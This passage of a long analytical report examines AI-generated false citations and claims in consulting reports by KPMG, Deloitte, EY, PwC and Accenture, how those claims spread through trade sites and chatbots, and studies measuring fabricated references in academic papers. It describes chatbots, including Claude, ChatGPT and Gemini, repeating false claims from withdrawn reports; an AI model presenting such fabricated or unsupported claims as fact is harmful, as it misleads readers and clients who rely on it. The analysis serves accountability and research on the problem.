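CXM left out KPMG's footnote number, so its readers couldn't tell that the passage had a source. It also introduced the case studies by praising KPMG's "bedrock of analysis over the 16 years of reports", but the 16 years refer to the customer survey, not the case studies.

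About a week after publication, CX Dive repeated the 55% figure and several survey results, including the claim of improvement "across all markets and sectors", which KPMG's own table contradicts. CXM had looked at the table and mentioned the lower score for Türkiye.

CX Dive also wrote that the American grocer H-E-B uses AI to predict what to stock. KPMG's case study on H-E-B has no citations, and GPTZero did not publish a check of it.

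GPTZero's list was incomplete. Wilkinson's (2026) *Modernising the Contact Center for Always On CX*, a long feature for the trade site CX Today, repeated the 55% figure and many survey scores. Outsource Accelerator's *Contact centers embrace ‘Total Experience’ in AI-driven CX shift* then drew on the KPMG report and that feature.

| Article | Survey results | 55% figure | Case studies with citations |
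|---|---|---|---|
| CXM | Yes | No | Octopus Energy |
| CX Dive | Yes | Yes | None |
| Wilkinson | Yes | Yes | None |
| Outsource Accelerator | No | No | None |

Neither CXM nor CX Dive had added a correction by July 2026, the month after KPMG withdrew the report. Wilkinson's feature had none on 17 June, but the news had broken only five days earlier. CX Dive arguably had little to correct, since nobody has shown that the 55% figure is false. CXM had a reason to add a note, though KPMG did not list the false claims in its statement.

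Other websites mostly repeated KPMG's general message. KPMG's firm in China republished a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by professional firms. A website for family offices, which manage the money of wealthy families, posted the report's introduction under the title *Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* and changed "customer" to "client". In Colombia, Outsourcing S.A.S. BIC based a blog post about the future of customer service on the report. eCommerceNews Australia's *Australian retailers lead in customer service as eyewear excels* (2025) covered KPMG's Australian rankings, which GPTZero did not dispute.

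Software may also have written some of the coverage. Mi3's *KPMG report identifies Mecca, Specsavers and ING as leaders in customer experience* (2024) summarized the previous KPMG report under the label "Automation with Editor curation". This shows that an AI-written summary of a consulting report can appear as news, but it doesn't show how Mi3 produced its article on the 2025 report.

### How one source comes to look like several

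GPTZero's Edward Tian told the Financial Times that errors by firms as credible as KPMG and EY increase "the risk of second-hand hallucinations". He meant false AI-generated claims that people or AI systems repeat because they trust the publisher.

KPMG's claim about Verbund, the Austrian electricity company, could have spread like this:

1. KPMG publishes the claim that Verbund's AI agents shift power between energy sources and connect to household appliances.
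2. Someone searches for examples of AI in the energy business. KPMG's page ranks highly because the site is well known and the page contains the right words.
3. A blogger or chatbot repeats the claim as "according to KPMG" but drops the endnote, which names the start-up Qurrent and might have made a reader suspicious.
4. Another writer cites the blogger. A reader who searches for the claim now finds three pages that agree.

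The third page adds no evidence. If three researchers investigate Verbund separately and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting it wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. If two of them copy the first, the chance that all three are wrong is still one in ten. The reader usually can't tell which happened, because the copies rarely give the original source in full.

Outsource Accelerator probably copied two KPMG quotations from CX Today, since it repeats wording that differs from KPMG's Belgian edition. Wilkinson quotes KPMG as defining Total Experience in one long sentence. The Belgian edition has the first half of that sentence in the foreword and the second half in the overview, where it ends a different definition. Outsource Accelerator prints the same combined quotation. It also repeats Wilkinson's quotation that "Customers" expect "personal" experiences, where the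 Belgian foreword has "People" and "personalized". KPMG may have used these versions elsewhere, but that is a less likely explanation.

A less innocent change in the same step seems to have turned a trade journalist's remark into a KPMG finding. Wilkinson wrote, in his own voice, that companies were moving to cloud software because their on-premises systems struggled with "scale, resilience, and integration". Outsource Accelerator made almost the same point but began it with "KPMG's study shows".

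### From a fintech blog to EY

The best-documented case of false claims spreading involves *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty programmes that EY Canada published in late 2025. EY retracted it a month before KPMG withdrew its own report.

About six months before EY's report, the British fintech magazine Financial IT published a blog post claiming that "more than $200 billion in points sit idle each year". The post's sources included "McKinsey & Company: Loyalty Economics Report (2022)", which GPTZero says McKinsey never published.

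EY listed the same nonexistent report in its table of sources, with a link to McKinsey's home page. It also used the $200 billion figure in two contradictory ways. In the executive summary, $200 billion is the value of the whole loyalty points market, of which 30–50% goes unused, but on page 10 it is the value of the unredeemed points alone. If the unredeemed points were worth $200 billion and made up 30–50% of the market, the whole market would be worth between $400 billion and about $667 billion.

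GPTZero concludes that EY took the reference from the blog. That is likely, because both cite the same title and use very similar wording about idle points. However, a McKinsey report on "loyalty economics" sounds plausible enough that an LLM could have invented the same title separately for each publication.

The Canberra Times cited EY's report in an article that more than 60 newspapers across Australia also ran. GPTZero doesn't say which of EY's claims the article used. It could have been one of the better ones, and the McKinsey reference may have spread no further.

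Syndication puts the same article in many newspapers, so 60 editors didn't each review EY's report and decide to trust it. The effect on readers is much the same, though, and a correction would have to reach all of those newspapers.

Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity also repeated false information from EY's report when GPTZero asked, "What is the average time to detect loyalty fraud?" The question doesn't mention EY, so it didn't direct the chatbots to the report. But the question is narrow, and the chatbots probably had far fewer other sources to draw on than they would for a question like "What is credit card fraud?"

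### What the chatbot screenshots show

GPTZero published one screenshot each from ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.5 Thinking as examples of chatbots citing KPMG's report. It warned that chatbots can strip claims of their context and make them harder to check.

Assuming the screenshots are genuine, each chatbot cited the report at least once. The screenshots don't show how often this happens, and GPTZero doesn't say how many questions it tried. If a chatbot cited the report in only 5% of its answers to a question, someone who asked that question 20 times would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one citation.

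The wording of the question also matters. If a user asks what KPMG found about agentic AI, a chatbot that summarizes the report is answering the question, though it should ideally mention that the report was withdrawn. It would be more worrying if a user asked how Verbund uses AI and the chatbot stated the claim about household appliances as fact, without mentioning KPMG.

To measure how often chatbots repeat KPMG's errors, a researcher could ask several of them neutral questions about the companies in the report and count the answers that contain the errors. Each question would have to be asked a fairly large number of times, because even if none of 100 answers repeated the error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

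GPTZero later published similar screenshots of Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini repeating false claims from a PwC report on the cybersecurity of electric vehicles. It argued that such reports can spread without any human readers if they are "indexed, bot-accessible, and keyword-adjacent", meaning that a search engine lists the page, a program can open it, and its words resemble the user's question. This is a good description of how a chatbot with web search finds sources, and it explains why a false claim could appear in an answer. But GPTZero again gave no figure for how often that happens.

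Some reporters overstated what the screenshots showed. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA wrote in *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) that KPMG's false claims had already entered the "indexing algorithms" of ChatGPT and Gemini, but screenshots of two conversations can't establish that.

InternetUA's article about KPMG's false claims, which it credited to another outlet's report on GPTZero's findings, added new mistakes. It listed the airline Emirates among the companies that had officially denied KPMG's claims, although GPTZero had reported no reply from Emirates. It also described the airline's robot, Sara, as having no AI functions, which GPTZero had not said.

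### Does withdrawing a report stop the repetition?

Withdrawing the report should make chatbots that search the web less likely to repeat its false claims, since they can't open a page that no longer exists. But KPMG at first removed the report from only some of its websites, and the articles about it stayed online. A chatbot asked about Octopus Energy could still find KPMG's passage on CXM, without the footnote or any warning.

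A model may also have learned a false claim during training. If a developer collected web pages while the report was online, deleting the report in June wouldn't remove it from that data or from models already trained on it. For most of the case studies, training is probably a smaller problem than web search, because few websites seem to have copied them and models rarely memorize claims that appear on so few pages.

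The publicity may have done more good than the deletion. A person or chatbot searching for the report's title can now find news stories about its errors. Those stories are less useful to someone who asks about one of the companies without mentioning KPMG, because the most relevant page may still be an old, uncorrected article. Some news stories also quote the false claims in full, and a careless summary could repeat a claim without the denial.

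GPTZero's screenshots can't show how well the withdrawal worked. Measuring that would have required asking the same questions before and after June and comparing the answers.

### Did KPMG poison the well?

Tian told the Financial Times that error-riddled publications by the Big Four "poison the well of information". He has a commercial interest in the warning, but such errors do spread. CXM, for example, reprinted a doubtful KPMG case study and did not correct it.

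There is much less evidence of harm. No one has publicly reported losing money or making a bad decision because of *Total Experience*. Many of its false claims would also do little damage on their own. For example, a reader who wrongly believes that Swiss Federal Railways has AI agents can still buy a ticket.

The false claims could do more damage together than individually, by persuading managers that their competitors are further ahead with AI agents than they are. Wilkinson relied heavily on KPMG's report when advising customer service centre managers to invest in agentic AI, but didn't repeat any of the case studies with citations. A company that followed this advice could buy software it doesn't need, and nobody would connect the purchase to the report's false claims, such as the one about UBS.

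Public articles probably also miss part of the report's audience. GPTZero said that EY's report may have circulated in client briefings and internal presentations, and that its public impact was difficult to measure. The same is true of KPMG's report, which was meant for potential clients.

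## How does the case compare with those at other consulting firms?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, journalists, academics and GPTZero found false citations in publications from all of the Big Four and from Accenture, a large consulting company that doesn't audit accounts. Some of these cases were worse than KPMG's *Total Experience* in some respects. Deloitte's errors were in advice that two governments had paid for, and Deloitte, EY and PwC all cited sources that seem not to exist. GPTZero never showed that KPMG had done this. But KPMG had described the operations of real organisations, and several of them said publicly that the descriptions were wrong.

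### Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, its system for imposing automated penalties on welfare recipients. Deloitte was to assess whether the system was working as intended and compare its code with the law and government policy. It delivered its final report in July 2025 under a contract worth A$440,000.

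Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book he knew didn't exist, attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. According to Shmatko, Esau and Cui in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, he approached the Australian Financial Review, whose reporters confirmed many more such errors. On 22 August 2025 a journalist emailed a list of them to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which gave Deloitte until the end of the day to respond. The department later released the emails, along with other documents, under freedom of information law.

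Deloitte had attributed two nonexistent books to Crawford. It had also cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", whose name combines those of a judge, Melissa Perry, and an academic, Natalie Cujes, and had cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The journalist added that Deloitte had used the article to justify a way of designing the software, when Carney was arguing against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

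GPTZero later checked all 141 citations. Shmatko and colleagues count 19 hallucinations, though their table lists 20. Those 20 entries refer to only 13 sources, because Deloitte cited one of the nonexistent Crawford books six times and the Perry speech three times. The department's review found more than 50 suspect citations, according to the same article.

Deloitte has explained its errors in much more detail than the other firms have, in a letter of 2 September 2025 that Australia's Department of Finance later released. Shortly before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a lawsuit that Deanna Amato had brought against the Australian government and to "complete and format citations" according to a style guide. For the citations, they gave the AI their source list and draft citations. Deloitte wrote that its investigation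 had confirmed the AI tools caused the citation errors. Shmatko and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that Deloitte never admitted this.

The letter may also explain how a formatting job could produce a citation to a book that doesn't exist. Crawford had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the two books. If a draft citation had only her name and a blog post's title, an LLM completing it in an academic style might have added Federation Press, which published a real book of hers in 2017. It would also have had to make up the page numbers, since a blog post has none. Deloitte has not confirmed that this happened with any particular citation, but the explanation makes it more plausible that KPMG's staff wrote rough endnotes and had an AI tool finish them.

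Everyone on Deloitte's team had received training in using AI responsibly, including on the importance of checking its output against the sources. Deloitte said its staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

The department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code, but not for the citations. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately and described the errors as poorly transcribed references. They had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause, she wrote, although Deloitte had assured the Department of Finance that they had. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Rishniw asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

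Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September. It had fixed the footnotes and reference list, revised its summary of the Amato case, edited the text for clarity, and added a disclosure of its AI use to the methods section. By Deloitte's own description, this disclosure covered the code analysis that the department had agreed to, and it did not tell readers that AI had produced the false citations.

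Deloitte refunded about 22% of the contract's value. The Department of Finance told a Senate hearing in October that the refund was A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the party whose senator had asked about it. Some news reports gave the refund as US$290,000, which is roughly the value of the whole contract. The amount doesn't measure the harm done, because the department had simply asked for its last payment back.

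Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is believable for the findings that came from examining the code. It's less convincing for the legal discussion, where Deloitte cited Crawford's nonexistent books seven times and got an important court case wrong. Deloitte presumably cited these sources to support its conclusions.

### Deloitte's health plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

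Deloitte's other report was longer and more expensive. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which has a shortage of nurses and doctors, hired Deloitte to write a plan for staffing its health system. The contract was initially worth C$1.1 million, according to the provincial government's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded*, but the province eventually paid nearly C$1.6 million, including tax. It published the 526-page plan in May 2025.

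That November, the local news outlet The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the citations did not exist or appeared not to. Two researchers denied having written papers that Deloitte attributed to them. Deloitte had cited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, for a study of whether a programme to keep nurses in rural areas was cost-effective. MacLeod said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, another nursing researcher, said that a paper with her name on it "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

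Deloitte also cited an article on the workload of respiratory therapists during the pandemic. The society that owns the cited journal confirmed that it had never published the article, The Independent reported in a follow-up, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

The claim about respiratory therapists was uncontroversial, and a real source for it probably exists. The other two claims were more important, because a government deciding how to spend its health budget would want to know whether anyone had measured what they asserted. Deloitte had used MacLeod's supposed study to argue that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones, and Tomblin Murphy's to argue that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective option.

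Deloitte Canada said it stood behind its recommendations and was making "a small number of citation corrections". It told Fortune that AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations", as Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. "Support" could mean that staff used AI to format references they already had, as in Australia, or to find references for sentences they had already written. The second seems more likely because the titles match Deloitte's claims so closely, but Deloitte has not said which it was.

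The province did not get a quick refund this time. Four months later, it was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The 2023 contract had no provisions about AI. The health department has since defended the plan, arguing that its long-term value is in a model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations did not affect.

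Ten days after the first article, the government added provisions on AI to its contract templates. In January 2026, it introduced forms that require bidders to declare every intended use of AI, and the province can refuse or restrict a use and audit it later. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* describes these changes. Under such rules, Deloitte would have had to disclose its use of AI for citations before it won the contract, though a firm that doesn't know what its staff are doing could still fail to declare a use. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions when The Canadian Press asked every province in early 2026.

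A resident, Chris Bruce, also complained to the provincial body that regulates accountants. The regulator first decided to investigate but concluded in May 2026 that it couldn't, as Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and only Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, was registered with the regulator. No member of the regulator had worked on the plan. Bruce objected that the consultants benefit from the accountants' reputation without having to meet their standards. He has a point, since most readers of a report with "Deloitte" on the cover wouldn't know there are two companies. The same structure would probably protect KPMG's consultants from a similar complaint.

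Brake also obtained emails in which government staff listed Deloitte among those who had approved a draft reply to The Independent and then passed on a "small edit" the firm had requested. The minister rejected that draft and wrote her own. The health department said it had consulted Deloitte only about the timing of the review.

### EY Canada's report on loyalty fraud

No client paid for EY's *Points of Attack*, the report whose false claims about loyalty points reached chatbots. EY Canada credited it to two partners and a senior manager. In May 2026, GPTZero judged 16 of the report's 27 citations to be hallucinated, and EY withdrew it.

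EY listed the sources in a table at the back, each with a web address, but almost all of the addresses were broken or fake. The addresses for two supposed Wired articles led to error pages, and one for TechCrunch led to a general list of posts on loyalty programmes. EY also cited a Forbes article called "The $200 Billion Loyalty Economy" by Blake Morgan, who writes for Forbes but has no article there with that title.

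Some of the 16 may be real articles that have disappeared, though it would be a strange coincidence if most were. GPTZero acknowledges this possibility for one citation but still calls it hallucinated, even though its own definition excludes dead links.

EY was also careless with statistics from real sources. It attributed the claim that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud to a post by the payment company Paystone, and five pages later to the fraud prevention company Forter. GPTZero traced the figure to a 2017 Ipsos survey, so it was about eight years old when EY published it. EY also claimed that attacks had risen by 89% since 2019, but elsewhere gave 89% as the rise from 2018 to 2019 alone. Forter's index partly supports the second version.

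### PwC Middle East and "Citizen Pulse"

In July 2026 GPTZero reported problems in four reports that PwC's Middle Eastern firm had published between 2024 and 2026. They covered government services, self-driving and electric vehicles, electric-vehicle cybersecurity, and agentic AI. The Financial Times verified the findings first, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. Like KPMG's report, PwC's were meant as marketing. A photo caption in The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes them as "designed to drum up consulting work".

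Only four citations across the four reports met GPTZero's definition of a vibe citation. The clearest is to an article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. PwC listed three authors, a journal, a volume, page numbers and a DOI, but GPTZero found no trace of the article. Another citation partly matches a real article on self-driving cars but gives the wrong authors and date. For the other two, PwC attributed titles to the World Economic Forum and MIT Technology Review that neither seems to have used.

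In PwC's *Transforming Governance* (2025), the claims were a bigger problem than the citations. PwC promoted "Citizen Pulse", an AI system for collecting and analysing citizens' opinions of public services, and said that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. For Denmark and Australia, PwC cited only the home pages of government websites. For the United States, it cited a 2022 press release from the software company Qualtrics that mentions neither Citizen Pulse nor the two American agencies that supposedly use it.

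GPTZero may go too far in concluding that PwC "appears to have hallucinated" both the product and its dealings with four countries. PwC's Australian firm ran surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, and consultants often keep their work for governments confidential. GPTZero itself says the claim about Australia could be roughly true if Citizen Pulse is just a survey. But PwC described it as much more advanced than a survey, and gave readers no reason to believe that any government had it.

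Some of the other errors are easier to confirm. PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles and cited the International Energy Agency, whose 2025 report gives the number as 3.58 million. In a passage about batteries, PwC cited a web page about product packaging laws.

The report on the cybersecurity of electric vehicles has a more direct trace of AI. One of its web addresses contains "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which ChatGPT adds to links so that websites can see where their visitors come from. Someone at PwC almost certainly copied the link from ChatGPT. This doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the report, and there is nothing wrong with finding a source through a chatbot and then reading it. KPMG's endnotes contain no web addresses, so they couldn't contain this kind of trace.

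PwC said it was updating some of the citations. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* said there was no direct indication of how the errors happened.

### Accenture blames human error

The Accenture case, from November 2026, involves three papers. One is a 2025 policy paper on agriculture that Accenture's African arm produced with IE University in Spain. GPTZero flagged 15 of its 89 citations. The other two are research papers that Accenture employees posted in 2026 on arXiv, a website where scientists share their work. GPTZero flagged seven of the 102 citations in *ContextEcho* and nine of the 54 in *Authenticity Debt*. Tech Times UK points out that GPTZero acknowledged neither was an official Accenture publication.

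The agriculture paper also has false claims. Accenture and IE University wrote that AI had improved the detection of a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1% accuracy, but according to GPTZero, the study they cited was about cocoa in Africa. The Chinese news service 中新经纬 reported in *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026) that the Financial Times also found case studies that did not seem to exist.

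Accenture told the Financial Times that it had reviewed the agriculture paper and found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations. It promised to correct and republish the paper but declined to explain how it had reached its conclusion. IE University more cautiously said its authors were checking the sources and data and would correct any errors they confirmed. Neither reply seems to have addressed the two research papers.

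Accenture could be right about some of the errors, since a researcher could easily put a study in the wrong continent. But the same mistake can involve both human error and AI hallucination, as when an employee copies a false reference from a chatbot without checking it. Without knowing what Accenture looked at, it's impossible to tell whether "no evidence" means that it ruled out AI or that nobody had kept a record. Deloitte's staff in Australia also spoke of badly transcribed references at first, but the firm confirmed less than two weeks later that AI was the cause.

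### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Publication | Type | Citations flagged as hallucinated or nonexistent | Firm's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Paid government review | 19 or 20 of 141 | Confirmed AI was the cause, corrected the report, refunded A$97,587 |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Paid government plan | At least 4 | Admitted using AI for some citations, corrected them |
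| EY Canada | Free report | 16 of 27 | Withdrew the report |
| KPMG | Free report | 16 of 45 | Withdrew the report, announced a review |
| PwC Middle East | Four free reports | 4 in total | Said it was updating some citations |
| Accenture and IE University | Policy paper | 15 of 89 | Accenture blamed human error and promised a corrected version |
| *ContextEcho* | Research paper by Accenture staff | 7 of 102 | None reported |
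| *Authenticity Debt* | Research paper by Accenture staff | 9 of 54 | None reported |

It would be a mistake to rank the documents by these numbers. EY would be worst at 59%, followed by KPMG at 36%, the agriculture paper and *Authenticity Debt* at 17% each, Deloitte's Australian report at 14% and *ContextEcho* at 7%.

The result depends heavily on who counts and what they count. GPTZero's figure for Deloitte's Australian report is 14% of 141 citations, but the share would be over 35% if the department's 50 suspect citations were all among those 141. KPMG's count would rise from 16 to 28 if it included citations with the milder verdict of "Unsure", and fall to zero if it included only sources that GPTZero had shown to be invented. GPTZero also checked the Deloitte report before it coined the term "vibe citation", so it may not have applied quite the same standard as it did later.

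Repeated citations also affect the counts. Deloitte cited a nonexistent book in six footnotes, so it counts six times. EY listed each source once in a table, so the same mistake would have counted once.

Citation style also affects the comparison, because vague references are hard to prove false. GPTZero couldn't reach a verdict on 12 of KPMG's short endnotes. PwC sometimes cited only a home page, which doesn't help readers check a claim. Such a citation isn't a hallucination, because the page exists, so a firm could get a perfect score by citing only home pages.

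PwC has the fewest flagged citations per report, but it made some of the least supported claims. In the Newfoundland and Labrador case, The Independent checked individual papers rather than a complete list, so its count of four is a minimum. None of these publications was chosen at random from the firm's work. GPTZero's search pipeline looks for reports with suspicious citations, and Rudge found the Australian errors because he happened to know Crawford. The table therefore can't show that EY is more careless than Deloitte, or that Accenture's other reports are any better.

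### Refunds, corrections and withdrawals

Errors in paid advice to a government deserve more concern than errors in a free marketing report. The Australian department needed to know whether it was penalizing people properly, Newfoundland and Labrador needed to hire nurses, and citizens paid for the work. But as customers, the governments could seek a remedy. The Australian department got a written explanation, a corrected report and a partial refund within about seven weeks of the first article. EY, KPMG and PwC had no customer to refund and no contract that required them to explain their errors.

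Withdrawing a report, as EY and KPMG did, is the quickest way to keep new readers from relying on it. It also lets the firm avoid listing what was wrong. A correction leaves readers with something they can use, but it can hide the errors just as well. Deloitte sent the Australian department a copy with all of its changes marked, but the email was headed "Not for distribution".

PwC's decision to update some citations is the least satisfying response because a better link can repair a reference to a real article, but it can't fix a claim if the claim is false. PwC would have to provide evidence from the Danish government that Denmark uses Citizen Pulse, or delete the claim.

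Deloitte in Canada and Accenture both issued corrections along with partial denials. Deloitte admitted that AI had been involved in the citations but denied that AI had written the report. Accenture acknowledged errors but denied that there was evidence of AI hallucinations. The cause matters less than the corrections to a reader deciding whether to trust the agriculture paper, but it matters a lot to a client deciding whether to trust Accenture's other work, because an AI tool that staff use every day could have put the same kind of error in many other documents.

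### What sets KPMG's report apart

News coverage in June emphasized the irony that KPMG had published AI errors in a report about AI. This was new at the time, because Deloitte had been writing about welfare and health staffing, and EY about fraud. It has since become less unusual, because one of PwC's four reports promoted agentic AI and Accenture's agriculture paper also dealt with AI.

KPMG's errors are still more awkward than Deloitte's because of its report's subject. KPMG was telling potential clients that other companies already had working AI agents, and the errors mostly made that claim look truer than it was. The nonexistent law books Deloitte cited didn't make anyone more likely to hire Deloitte.

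The denials in the KPMG case are more distinctive. In the Deloitte cases, Crawford, MacLeod and Tomblin Murphy denied writing the works attributed to them. Their denials are excellent evidence about the citations and don't depend on GPTZero's tools. But they don't show whether Deloitte's claims are true, and Deloitte could replace a nonexistent paper on recruiting nurses with a real one, if a real one supports the claim. UBS and Swiss Federal Railways rejected KPMG's claims about their own activities. KPMG had cited a real article about UBS under its correct title, and changing the endnote would not have made the claim true.

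## Are false citations becoming more common?

False citations have become much more common in academic papers since 2023. Court decisions about them also multiplied until early 2026, though the number may now be falling. Nobody seems to have published a measurement that could show whether false citations are becoming more common in consulting reports.

### What would show a rise

GPTZero warned that citation hallucinations were rising, and TechRadar used the warning as the one-line summary of its article on KPMG's *Total Experience*. To test this claim, a researcher would have to compare the same kind of document from several years, choosing and checking the documents in the same way each year. Some of those years should be before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

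The early years matter because false references existed before LLMs. Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes the blog aarontay, discusses a reference to a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. He suspects that most people at first assumed an LLM had invented it. A study of 2025 alone would count old mistakes like this one as new.

The growing list of exposed consulting reports doesn't meet this standard. GPTZero, which sells the tool it uses, searches for reports with suspicious citations and publishes selected cases. Shmatko and colleagues also invite readers to suggest documents to check. GPTZero's series on consulting reports only began in earnest in spring 2026, with EY's report. A chart of exposed reports by date would therefore jump in 2026 even if consultants had made the same number of errors every year.

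### 111 million references

The best evidence comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from January 2020 to August 2025. Three of its four sources, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold mainly preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, archives published biomedical papers.

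Their program searched two large catalogues of research for a title similar to the one in each reference, and matched 95.1% of the references. An LLM then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired titles the program had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched, and the researchers looked for those in Google Scholar.

Some of the references still unmatched are real works that the catalogues lack. To allow for these, Zhao and colleagues treat the unmatched share before late 2022, which was fairly stable, as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess as hallucinated. If the unmatched share were 1% before LLMs and 1.4% now, for example, they would estimate that 0.4% of references are hallucinated.

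| Source | Papers checked | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extrapolated the widely quoted figure of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 from these results by assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random 10% of the papers. The figure is therefore an estimate rather than a count of identified false references, and its last few digits are not reliable.

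The trend is more reliable than the total. The share of unmatched references began to rise in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024, with no sign of levelling off. Better detection can't explain this, because the researchers used the same method for every year. Catalogues may be slower to list the newest papers, which would inflate the share for recent years, but that wouldn't explain why papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

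Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, because the program accepts a reference with a real title even if the listed authors are wrong. They found that the false references were spread thinly over many papers, not concentrated in a few. Journals' checks removed few of them. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the unmatched references were still in the published version.

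### A much lower estimate with the same trend

A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate.

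Topaz's group, however, found far fewer false references than Zhao and colleagues did. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the group counted 4,046 among 97.1 million references. (The Retraction Watch article has 4,406, presumably a misprint.) On a rough calculation, the group's rate for 2025 was one reference in 12,000, against about one in 370 in Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central that August. The rates differ by a factor of about 30, although both groups studied the same archive.

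Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's group left out. It started with 126 million and could verify only those with a working identifier, such as a DOI. An invented reference often has no working identifier, so the audit would have skipped many of them. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article found over 300 suspicious papers by searching reference lists for the placeholder authors "Doe J" and "Smith J". Zhao and colleagues may have overcounted, if some of their excess consists of real works that are hard to find.

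The Lancet audit also covers no years before ChatGPT, and it couldn't establish what caused the false references. Topaz's group suggested paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes, according to Practical Neurology. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the group had published too few details of its AI-assisted method. None of the critics Retraction Watch quoted denied that the number of false references was rising.

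### NeurIPS and other conferences

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes GPTZero's best-known academic investigation, which covered the NeurIPS conference. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and confirmed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them, or 1.1% of the papers scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

Some errors were obvious, such as two references that listed the author as "Firstname Lastname". At least 13 of the 100 false citations were in a single paper. GPTZero checked only one year of NeurIPS papers, so this result can't show that false citations are becoming more common.

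The true share is probably higher than 1.1%. GPTZero wrote that it had found hundreds of hallucinated citations, and published the 100 that its staff had confirmed. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinations in roughly one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025, even though it counted only references to works that don't exist or that have substantially wrong author lists. That figure may be too high, since automated checkers often flag good references, but the paper also found increases after ChatGPT's release at several of the conferences it studied.

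*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, found that the number of papers with hallucinated references at three computational linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of all papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025 and found invalid or fabricated citations in 604 of them (1.07%), with an 80.9% increase in 2025.

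The newest of these studies, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), reports much smaller numbers. A manual check of computing education papers found three hallucinated references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. The 17 were in only seven publications, so two or three careless teams could have caused much of the increase.

### Does a false reference invalidate a paper?

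The NeurIPS board told Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". GPTZero pointed out that the conference's own policy treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting or revoking a paper. Both can be right, since a paper can break the rules and still report a sound experiment.

Medical editors disagree about the remedy. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of *JAMA* journals, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only when the false references are central to its conclusions, and prefers a correction when they are incidental. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but one had 18 out of 30.

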